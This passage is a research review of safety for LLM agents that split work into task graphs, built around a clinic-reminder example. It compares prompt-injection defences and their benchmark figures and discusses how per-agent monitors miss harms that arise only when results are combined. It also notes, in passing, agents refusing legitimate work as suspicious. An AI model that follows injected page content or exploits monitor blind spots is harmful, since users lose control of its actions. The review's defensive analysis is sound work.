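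PACT stopped every attack on AgentDojo with the three models that Fan and colleagues call strongest. It completed 38% to 46% of tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL and 46% to 60% with no defence. The security result rests on very few cases, because even with no defence only one of the 27 attacks succeeded against each of two models, and three against the other. The gain in task completion over CaMeL is better supported, but the explanation for it is doubtful, since *CaMeLoT* describes a CaMeL policy as receiving each argument with its own tags. Such a policy could treat recipients and text differently, so CaMeL's lower completion rate may come from the particular policies used or from errors in its programs.

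### Bad content and wrongly traced data

Suppose the guidance page gives the wrong age for a check-up. E copies the mistake into the drafts, and F sends them to the right patients. No tool call looks wrong, because every subtask is in the plan, the recipients are trusted, and the rule allows untrusted text. An and colleagues treat attacks that only change text as out of scope, and Fan and colleagues exclude harmful material in a permitted content argument. The clinic could have someone read the drafts, or it could use approved wording and take only a date or number from the page, though a value of the right type could still be wrong.

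Another limit is that the checker can pass labels only along the dependencies it has. In the version of the clinic plan with placeholders, `$4` records that F reads D's output, so a program can trace the data without having to infer the link. ACE and CaMeL get the same information from the code of their plans. AgentArmor has to use a language model to infer dependencies, and if the model misses the link between the guidance page and a recipient, the untrusted label never reaches F. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit such mistakes.

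PACT also has to infer some of its links. It traces values by exact matches and simple rules, then uses a language model for the unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it correctly identified the source of a value 77.4% of the time and the role of an argument 87.1% of the time. If each of the clinic plan's eight arrows had an independent 77.4% chance of being right, PACT would trace all eight correctly in only about 13% of runs. Some of these mistakes would be harmless or would only block legitimate work, because PACT chooses the less trusted label when it is unsure. Tracing sources across steps still matters for security, which fell from 100% to 80% when Fan and colleagues turned it off in a controlled test.

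### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works badly if the agent needs to read something before it can decide what to do. For example, the guidance page might say that patients with a certain condition should get a phone call instead of a message. The clinic's planner could not have included the call without this information. If the agent adds the call after reading the page, a web page has changed what the clinic does, and an agent that can add steps this way could also add one from a harmful page.

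*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes during the run, so the benchmark hardly tests this problem. Those 6 tasks cannot explain all of CaMeL's loss of 25 percentage points on AgentDojo. The count is also hard to reconcile with IPIGuard's results, where forbidding extra reads reduced the number of completed tasks by 17. GPT-4o-mini may have left out reads that a better planner would have included from the start.

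Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks, averaging 7.1 steps, in shopping, software projects and daily life. During each task the agent finds at least one legitimate instruction it needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives their GPT-4o results with no defence and with three defences that limit what the agent can do. Progent updates the agent's permissions during the task, and DRIFT starts from a plan but can approve departures from it.

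| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero to its fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed, since they are why *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on these tasks. By *AutoDojo*'s classification, the request leaves the action itself open in only 12 of the tasks, leaves only the parameters open in 30, and specifies everything in 18. A plan with gaps, like IPIGuard's, might therefore do better than CaMeL, but Li, Wen and colleagues did not test it. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas in practice a clinic could have its agent ask a manager before adding a phone call.

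An and colleagues accept the loss for one kind of task. They argue that if a user tells an agent to read a to-do list and do whatever it says, the user has authorised the list's contents, and a harmful item looks like any other. AgentArmor lets the operator choose whether to allow such requests. If the operator allows them, the agent completes more legitimate tasks, but more attacks succeed. Most of AgentArmor's remaining failures involve requests of this kind.

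Newer designs let outside content supply details without letting it authorise actions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result may supply the file's name, but a request in that result to send a copy to someone else has no authority. The proposed system, SARA, lets the agent read everything, records which actions outside content has suggested, and checks calls with real effects against the user's request and the results of earlier authorised steps. At most 0.63% of attacks succeeded in each of four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. SARA still relies on a language model to judge what the user authorised, so a misjudgement can let through an unauthorised call.

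The same paper describes AuthGraph, which is closer to a plan. AuthGraph uses the request to build a graph of expected tool calls and to list which tools may supply each sensitive argument. It then compares this graph with the sources of the data in the actual run. It can extend the graph at points set in advance, but only with tools already approved. For the clinic, the graph could require F's recipients to come from D, so a run that took them from C would not match. If the planner had mistakenly written C instead of D, the faulty run would match the graph.

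## Safe subtasks that add up to an unsafe whole

A manager who reviewed the faulty clinic plan one subtask at a time would approve all seven. The clinic wants its agent to export the list, remove the patients who opted out and send the reminders, and the subtask descriptions are the same in both versions of the plan. The fault is in an arrow between two subtasks, so it doesn't appear in the description of either one.

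Two results can also be harmless separately and harmful together, even when every arrow is correct. Suppose the clinic asks its agent to share data with an outside analyst. One subtask sends a table of record numbers and diagnoses, for a study of how common each condition is. Another sends record numbers and names, so the analyst can look for duplicate records. Neither table alone reveals anyone's diagnosis, but the analyst can match the record numbers across the two and learn each patient's diagnosis.

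### A proof with three elements

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe. A capability is anything a system can do or obtain, and rules specify which capabilities together make another one available. The analyst example has three capabilities:

- u₁: diagnoses by record number
- u₂: names by record number
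- f: diagnoses by name, the forbidden result

It has one rule, {u₁, u₂} → f, which applies only when u₁ and u₂ are both present.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in the set. To compute it, a program starts with A, adds the outputs of each rule whose inputs are all present, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from {u₁, u₂}, the program adds f in the first round and stops after the second, which adds nothing.

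| Starting set | Closure | Contains f |
|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | {u₁} | No |
| {u₂} | {u₂} | No |
| {u₁, u₂} | {u₁, u₂, f} | Yes |

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. By this definition, {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe but their union is not, which proves the theorem. This could not happen if every rule had only one input, because anything reachable from the union would then be reachable from one of the two sets.

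Testing a given set is fast. The program can count each rule's missing inputs the way an executor counts unfinished dependencies. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k inputs each, the test takes time proportional to n + m × k.

An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one element makes it safe. Testing whether a set of s elements is minimal takes s + 1 closures, one for the whole set and one for each subset missing one element. Spera classifies this test as coNP-complete, but s + 1 closures take only polynomial time, so the classification cannot be right unless P = NP.

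Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, and so is finding the smallest one. Suppose a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and each can be supplied by either of two tools that supply nothing else. Any choice of one tool per ingredient is a minimal unsafe set, so 40 tools produce 1,048,576 of them. If some tools can supply several ingredients, finding the smallest unsafe set means finding the fewest tools that cover all 20, a problem with no known fast method in general. The clinic can review a plan without solving either problem, because it knows which tools the plan uses and can compute one closure for all of them.

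Spera also claims that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, and uses this claim to support a guarantee about choosing capabilities. The three-element example contradicts the claim, because u₂ adds one element to an empty set but two to {u₁}. The main theorem does not depend on this claim. Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions can give someone more access than intended.

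### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, to see how often real jobs have this structure. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results together (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench).

The TaskBench figure relies on dependencies that people had already labelled. For ToolBench, an automatic rule inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled 50 records by hand. The two labellers agreed well with each other, but that doesn't show how often the rule was right. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks, where the rule could be compared with independent labels, but had no results from them yet.

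The 42.6% figure measures how jobs are structured, not how often they cause harm. The clinic plan would count towards it because E needs both the patient list and the guidance page, which is an ordinary combination. The study does not report how many of the joint dependencies led to a forbidden result.

Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. These interests matter more for the benchmark figures and the claims about how useful the methods are than for the three-element proof, which anyone can check by hand.

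### Reviewing the whole graph

Spera contrasts the rules above with graphs in which an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. Such a graph can represent {u₁, u₂} → f only with an extra node for "both", which Spera concedes can be added. A task DAG already shows joins such as F, so it doesn't have this problem. The theorem is therefore an argument against approving subtasks one at a time. It doesn't show that a reviewer of the whole graph must miss the danger.

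Even the whole graph may not include the point where the danger arises. In the analyst example, no arrow connects the two subtasks that send tables, because the analyst combines the tables outside the plan. Labeling both tables "private" would not reveal the problem either, since combining two private inputs gives the same label. A checker would need a rule about what a recipient can learn from both tables, and would have to compute a closure for each recipient from everything the plan sends them.

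Checking one closure can replace many separate tests. The clinic's seven subtasks form 120 combinations of two or more. In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is safe, so if the closure of all seven contains nothing forbidden, none of the 120 combinations needs its own test.

That property also limits what closure can check. Deleting the opt-out check would make the clinic's correct plan unsafe, even though the remaining steps are a subset of a safe plan. Spera's rules describe what a system can reach and cannot express that one action must come before another. Suppose the clinic added a rule that a full contact list and a sending tool together make it possible to message patients who opted out. Closure would reject both the faulty plan and the correct one, because both include the list and the tool. Closure is therefore useful for ruling out results that should never become possible,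 but the earlier test that every path from C to F passes through D is better suited to steps that must come first.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, separately prove that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together. They also prove that no list of approved agents can solve the problem. Suppose P₁ is unsafe only when it works with Q₁, and P₂ only when it works with Q₂. The list must include P₁ and Q₂, and also P₂ and Q₁, because both pairs are safe. But it then also permits the unsafe pair of P₁ and Q₁.

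Checking the whole team removes this obstacle but can take a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson construct teams in which each agent is simple enough to check completely, yet deciding whether the team is safe is PSPACE-hard, so no fast method is known. Their result covers everything the agents might do as they exchange messages. Checking a written plan is a much smaller task because its subtasks and arrows are fixed.

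### Context that disappears when a job is split

A subtask's description may omit the purpose of the work. "Look up contact details for these 200 people" could be part of a reminder service, a marketing campaign or an attempt to collect debts, and an agent that sees only this sentence cannot tell which. It might help with something the clinic would never allow, or refuse a legitimate request because it looks suspicious. The clinic could add a line to every subtask stating what the whole job is for, which would use few tokens and expose no patient data.

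*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) points out that individually harmless actions may cause problems in combination, so people can also split a harmful aim into ordinary-looking requests.

Splitting a task can also hide how parallel branches affect each other. *HyperAgent* gives the example of a login tool, which passes no data to other tools but opens a session that they need. Suppose the agent on C logs in to the patient database with an account that can read everything, and the agent on E runs on the same computer. The agent on E could then use the open session to read medical notes that it doesn't need for drafting reminders. C is safe alone, and E would have no session to use without it. The plan has no arrow between them, so a reviewer would have no reason to consider them together.

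A program can look for such conflicts if it has a record of what each subtask reads and changes. It checks every pair of subtasks that the arrows leave unordered, and flags the pair if one subtask changes something that the other reads or changes. The clinic plan has 21 pairs, but only five are unordered: A and B, B and C, B and D, C and E, and D and E. The version with 803 subtasks has 319,201 unordered pairs, far too many for a person to check but manageable for a program. The results depend on the accuracy of the record, which might, for example, omit the session that a contact lookup opens.

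The order of subtasks may matter even without a shared database. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that teams of language models can give very different outputs when the same models act in a different order, and that an early judgement can spread through a team whether or not it is correct. If a single agent carries out the clinic plan in one conversation, each of the nine valid orders gives it a different history to read before it drafts the messages. The drafts may therefore differ, even though the arrows in the graph do not distinguish between these orders.

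Dividing the review between people creates another gap. Suppose a data officer reviews A, C and D, and a doctor reviews B and E. In the faulty plan, the data officer sees the agent export the list, find the contact details and remove the patients who opted out, in the right order. The doctor sees nothing wrong with the guidance page or the drafts. Both approve their branches, but neither has checked where F gets its recipients. The clinic can close this gap by assigning each join to a reviewer who can see all the branches leading into it.

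Automatic monitors have the same gap. Franco and Gershenson distinguish between one agent that combines its own results and several agents that pass results to each other. In the first case, a monitor can see everything but may be unable to tell whether the combination is dangerous. In the second, each agent's monitor may see only a harmless part. A monitor with access to every agent would help, but the agents may belong to different organisations with separate safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends monitoring a system's overall state and its intermediate steps.

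### Isolating the dangerous part

Splitting a job can also make a danger easier to control. In the clinic plan, only F contacts patients, so the clinic can give the sending tool to F's agent alone and put an approval gate just before F. If one agent did the whole job as a single subtask, it would need the sending tool from the start, and a reviewer would have no obvious place to stop it.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, use splitting to refuse the harmful part of an instruction and carry out the rest. In one example, a user asks a household robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven running with its door open. The first request is legitimate and the second is a fire hazard. Their system, RuleGraph, works in five stages:

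1. It turns six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone, into rules for the objects around the robot, such as never touching a person while holding a knife.
2. It splits the instruction into chunks, and a language model judges each chunk in the context of the full instruction.
3. The model sets aside the chunks it has rejected and looks for harmful combinations among the rest. If it finds one, it removes the fewest chunks that would break the combination. It also removes chunks that no longer have a purpose.
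4. It writes a goal based on the remaining chunks and checks whether reaching that goal would itself cause harm.
5. It creates a separate node for each relevant rule. Each node plans for the whole goal and revises its plan until the plan satisfies the rule. The system then merges the nodes in pairs until one plan satisfies every rule.

The nodes in this graph represent safety rules, so it is not a task DAG. The second and third stages are the most relevant to the clinic. A model that judged the analyst's two tables separately could approve both, but the third stage would prompt it to consider them together. It would then need to remove only one table, and the analyst could still do half of the work.

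Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with four alternatives, all using GPT-4o. One had no safety check, and another wrote a single plan and revised it after comments from a judge. RoboGuard translates safety rules into formal logic and checks the plan against them, while SafePlan screens the instruction before writing a plan and verifying it. The RoboGuard benchmark contains 70 instructions that the robot should refuse completely. Taheri and colleagues wrote the Compound benchmark, which has 97 longer instructions. Most of these mix legitimate requests with one harmful request, and a system counted as correct only if it refused the harmful part and completed all of the legitimate part.

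| Method | RoboGuard: harmful plans | RoboGuard: correct | Compound: harmful plans | Compound: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan with a judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |
| RuleGraph with one node for all rules | – | – | 2.1% | 67.0% |

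RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set that contained nothing harmful, so it did not avoid harmful plans by refusing everything. However, zero harmful plans in 97 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The large differences in correct results on Compound are partly due to the scoring, because RoboGuard and SafePlan accept or refuse each instruction as a whole. The rates of harmful plans are a fairer comparison, and on Compound RuleGraph produced harmful plans for only five fewer instructions than SafePlan.

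The last row of the table reports the only ablation, a test in which researchers remove part of a system to see what that part contributes. Taheri and colleagues replaced the separate nodes with a single node that received all the rules at once. This version produced two harmful plans instead of none and handled 65 instructions correctly instead of 81. It still split each instruction, judged each chunk in context and checked for combinations, so the test does not measure what those stages contribute.

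The single-node version and the simpler method that used a judge's comments both revise one plan in response to criticism, but the single-node version handled 65 of the Compound instructions correctly and the simpler method only 18. The comparison is rough, but splitting the instruction and writing a safe goal probably account for much of that gap. It remains unknown how much the combination check adds on its own.

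### Supervising work through its parts

Some AI safety researchers have proposed splitting tasks to supervise work that is too large or difficult for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. An expert's overall impression may be wrong, and waiting ten years to see how each design performs is too slow. But the expert may be able to ask useful smaller questions, such as what each design would cost and which groups of passengers it would serve badly.

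Iterated amplification is a method of training a model in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round its copies are slightly better, so the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which reduces the human work. The person can look at small parts of a long document as needed, without having to read all of it.

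Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split real tasks well enough, because a fixed program did all the splitting.

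This method doesn't give a reviewer a plan to inspect, because the subquestions are gone once training ends and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way. The research organisation Ought argued for supervising the process by which a system reaches an answer, instead of only its outcomes. A task DAG fits that idea better, because a reviewer can inspect its steps before the work begins.

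One objection to both approaches is that some judgements cannot be divided into parts. An example is whether a clinic reminder could reveal a patient's condition to a relative. The wording may be acceptable for a patient with a private telephone, and the number may be correct, but the message could still cause harm if the patient shares a telephone with family. Someone who checks only the texts or only the contact details cannot judge this. Christiano and colleagues concede a related point, that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

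They reply that the trained model may learn to consider a problem as a whole even if people split it during training. They add that splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the job does not need parallel parts. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite conflicting interests, and the copies should not have such conflicts because they are all trained only to solve the problem.

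These replies are stronger for training than for safety review. A method that improves answers by 10% on average helps in training because the gains can accumulate over many rounds, but a reviewer who finds 10% more faults may still miss the one that matters. The argument about shared interests also assumes that training has worked as intended, which a safety review should not take for granted.

In iterated amplification, a person combines the answers and can ask more questions before deciding, which avoids the mistake of assuming that the whole is safe because every part was approved. In the clinic, that person could ask which patients share a telephone and then compare those numbers with the drafts. But if neither the subquestions nor their answers mention shared telephones, the person has no reason to ask.

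## What human reviewers catch in a plan

Reviewing a plan in advance protects the clinic only if the reviewers notice what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks and found that they trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

### A test with step lists

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote each plan as a numbered list with up to three levels, then turned each top-level step into one tool call in a simulated environment. About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before execution, and the others had to accept the plan. About half of each group then approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while the rest saw only the results. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

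Three of the plans had flaws:

- For a currency exchange, one top-level step covered both buying euros and selling dollars. The agent took only one action per step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second.
- For a credit card payment, the user gave only the last five digits of the card, and no step looked up the full number.
- For a television repair, the last step was to notify the user, which no tool could do. In the published example, the agent booked the repair twice.

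He et al. scored every plan out of 5 and asked each participant whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct.

| Task | Original score | Average score after editing | Right judgements in the four groups |
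|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Participants in the two groups that could not edit the plans all judged the same six. On average, they trusted both the flawed and the correct plans 87% of the time, so their answers were almost no help in identifying the flawed ones.

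The scoring is harsh in places because it compares trust with the plan's score, not with the outcome. The flawed card payment plan succeeded in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency exchange task. The original plan failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. Each step sounds sensible, and a reader can spot the fault only by remembering that the agent takes one action per step, a rule the participants had learned in a tutorial.

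The next table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly, depending on when people were involved.

| Task | Never | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
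| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved the currency plan, though most people still did not split its faulty step. But editing lowered the average score of the television repair plan and of all three correct plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. In the clinic plan, one careless deletion could remove the opt-out check.

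The trip to Japan was the only task where involvement in execution clearly helped. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, because the itineraries did not exist yet. Even when a person approved each action, more than three-quarters of the trips were wrong. Involvement also made the work more demanding and people less confident in the results. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

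GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models of 2026, which should make fewer mistakes, though the ones that remain may be harder to spot. The participants were crowd workers who earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result and lost nothing if a simulated payment went wrong. A clinic manager has more at stake and knows the work better. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a flaw from that of risk. Finally, the plans were lists, so a reader had to work out that the payment needed a card number and that no earlier step supplied it. A graph might have made the gap easier to see.

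### Editing a plan together with the agent

Newer interfaces give people more ways to work on a plan. Magentic-UI, built for agents that use a web browser, lets the user edit the plan, take over the browser during the run, and approve any action the agent cannot reverse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use it.

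In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. As with the trip to Japan, the mistake arose during execution, so editing the plan in advance would not have revealed it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also note that users of Cocoa, another system for working with an agent, spent more time inspecting outputs than on any other kind of interaction.

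*VeriPlan* (2025) combines a language model with formal verification so users can see where a plan conflicts with their requirements. Six participants said its "mind map layout" helped them understand the system. This is encouraging, but people can find a layout clear and still miss a fault in the plan.

A system from the University of Tokyo comes closer to the clinic's situation, because its operators correct a task DAG. In *A Human-in-the-Loop DAG Refinement Framework*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe how a language model splits an instruction into tasks for construction robots and lists each task's dependencies. The interface draws the graph with starting tasks in red, intermediate ones in orange and final ones in purple. A panel beside each node lists the task's steps, robot type and objects. An operator who sees a mistake describes it in ordinary language, and the model writes a new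 graph.

The test used 12 plans with dependency errors. Operators corrected all 12 within three rounds of dialogue, averaging 1.42 rounds with Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and 1.17 with GPT-4.1. This shows that a model can usually repair a graph once someone points out the error. It is weaker evidence that people find errors, because every plan contained one. For the same reason, the test could not show whether operators would damage correct plans. It also did not compare the graphs with a list version, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues do not say how many operators took part.

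Their simulation also shows a problem that the graph did not reveal. An operator told a dump truck to inspect a puddle, and the model produced a graph with one task, driving to the puddle, without showing the route. A minute later, the operator saw that the truck was about to drive through the puddle and told the system to avoid it. The model then added an avoidance task and made the inspection depend on it.

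### Graphs, lists and logs

Evidence on whether a graph helps people find errors comes mostly from tasks other than reviewing plans. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The solutions came from a collection in which nine-tenths contained a planted error. In the graph format, nodes were values and arrows were the calculations connecting them.

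| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 |
| Interactive program-like steps | 82.5% | 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The graph did best, but much of its lead over plain text may come from other features. The interactive text had the same coloured highlights, problem summary and buttons for moving through the steps, and it trailed the graph by only 5 points. With about 31 people per format, that gap could be due to chance. Checking the clinic plan also requires knowing that some patients opted out, while a mathematics problem contains everything a reader needs to check the answer.

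Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a second study, which asked 12 people to judge answers that an agent had already produced. People recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart, 12 of 23 with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. Still, several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

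The arrows in that flowchart showed the order of the steps, but not which result each step used. If the clinic's agent worked through its subtasks in order from A to G, such a flowchart would look the same for the correct plan and the faulty one.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of showing how steps connect. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

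Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Plus the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
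| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts then lowered the rate from 32.5% to 24.2%. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so linking may have no effect. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, where links ought to help most, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display, though 30 decisions are too few to rule out a benefit.

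*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that people located a coding agent's errors better with a visual display of its work than with its ordinary terminal output. The two presentations differed in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped. *Graph of Trace* (2026) presented a scientific agent's work as a graph and asked experts to rate it, but did not test whether the graph helped them find more errors.

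None of these studies isolates the effect of showing reviewers the dependencies in a plan. A direct test would need three groups of reviewers to read the same subtasks, with a fault like the clinic's in half of the plans. The first group would see no dependencies, the second would read them in words, such as "F takes its recipients from C", and the third would see them as arrows. Without the second group, a benefit from the information could be mistaken for a benefit from the drawing.

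### Where an approval gate belongs

A person can also review results during the run, at an approval gate. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes using such gates to get clarification as well as permission. In a task DAG, the gate's position determines what the reviewer can see.

Suppose the clinic adds a gate H at which a manager must approve the work before F sends the messages.

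| Position of H | Ancestors of H | What the manager is sure to have |
|---|---|---|
| Before A | None | The plan alone |
| After D | A, C, D | The recipients |
| After E | A, B, E | The texts |
| After D and E | A, B, C, D, E | The recipients and the texts |
| After F | A, B, C, D, E, F | A record of messages already sent |

A gate H is guaranteed to show the results of its ancestors and anything that existed before the plan started, but nothing else. If a subtask X is not an ancestor of H, none of H's ancestors can depend on X, because X would then be an ancestor of H too. The executor can therefore finish all of H's ancestors and open the gate before it starts X.

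X may still happen to finish in time. With two agents, D finishes at minute 9 and E at minute 10, so the recipient list would normally be ready at a gate that depends only on E. But if the opt-out register were slow, or a single agent drafted the messages first, the manager would have to decide without the list. A test run with two agents would not reveal this problem.

A three-minute review at a gate after both D and E would also delay the end of the job from minute 12 to minute 15. A one-minute review of the recipients straight after D would cause no delay, because F has to wait for E until minute 10 anyway. The clinic could use separate gates for recipients and texts, but then neither reviewer could judge whether a text suited its recipient.

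Placing the manager's review, H, after D and E does not protect the clinic from the faulty plan. The manager would see D's filtered list and approve it, and F would then send messages to everyone on C's list. Requiring every path to F to pass through H prevents this, because the manager then reviews exactly what F will use, which in the faulty plan is C's list. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle to individual actions. Their display takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review.

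### Steps that cannot be undone

The best place for a gate is usually just before the first irreversible step, which is F in the clinic plan. The clinic can discard the results of A to E, but a gate after F can only help it decide how to respond to a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, reports that software practitioners also consider whether an action can be undone when they decide what an agent may do.

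In the version where D deletes opted-out patients from the contact database, the plan needs another gate, because the deletion is permanent unless the clinic has a backup. A gate before D could show the contact details from C but not which patients D will delete, because D selects them only when it runs. The clinic can solve this by splitting D into two steps. The first lists the patients to delete, and the second deletes exactly those patients after the manager approves the list. The same split works for any step that makes a decision and acts on it, such as choosing a supplier and paying it.

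Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a range of authority from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions under approval, to changing things directly. They warn that having a button to take over from an agent does not prove that a person has effective control. If F sends 200 messages within a minute, the manager may not be able to press the button in time. A gate stops the work by default, so the manager does not have to react quickly.

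A gate should let the reviewer suggest changes as well as approve or reject. In the Magentic-UI study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The clinic's manager might want to leave out three patients or correct a sentence. The gate then passes the manager's changes to F, and those changes can introduce errors. If the manager adds a patient by hand, the new list should go through the opt-out check again.

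### How many gates a reviewer can handle

Adding a gate before every subtask would give people more chances to catch mistakes, but it would also make them more likely to stop reading what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases through a setting called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

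These figures do not show how often people approve requests without reading them, because the collection contains only reported cases. None of the studies described here measures that rate. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a short description, but they could have read the whole description and still lacked the necessary facts.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of the eight participants said that being able to take control of an agent at any time did not tell them when to look. They wanted the agent to ask for confirmation at useful moments, and one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job themselves. People accepted fewer requests for confirmation when the agent was accurate.

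The clinic plan with 803 subtasks has 200 sending steps. If each had its own gate and each decision took 33 seconds, as with the linked display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the manager would spend about 1 hour and 50 minutes approving messages. A single gate for the whole batch would replace 200 interruptions with one, but the manager would still have to decide how many messages to read.

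Violations are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in an experiment where half of the requests are unsafe. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers perform as they did with the linked display. They would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe requests but also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones. Only about 1 refusal in 20 would prevent a violation. Reviewers who learned this might start approving everything. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare. People would have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make if they reviewed only at a few gates before irreversible steps and automatic checks handled the rules a program can test.

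### What to show at the gate

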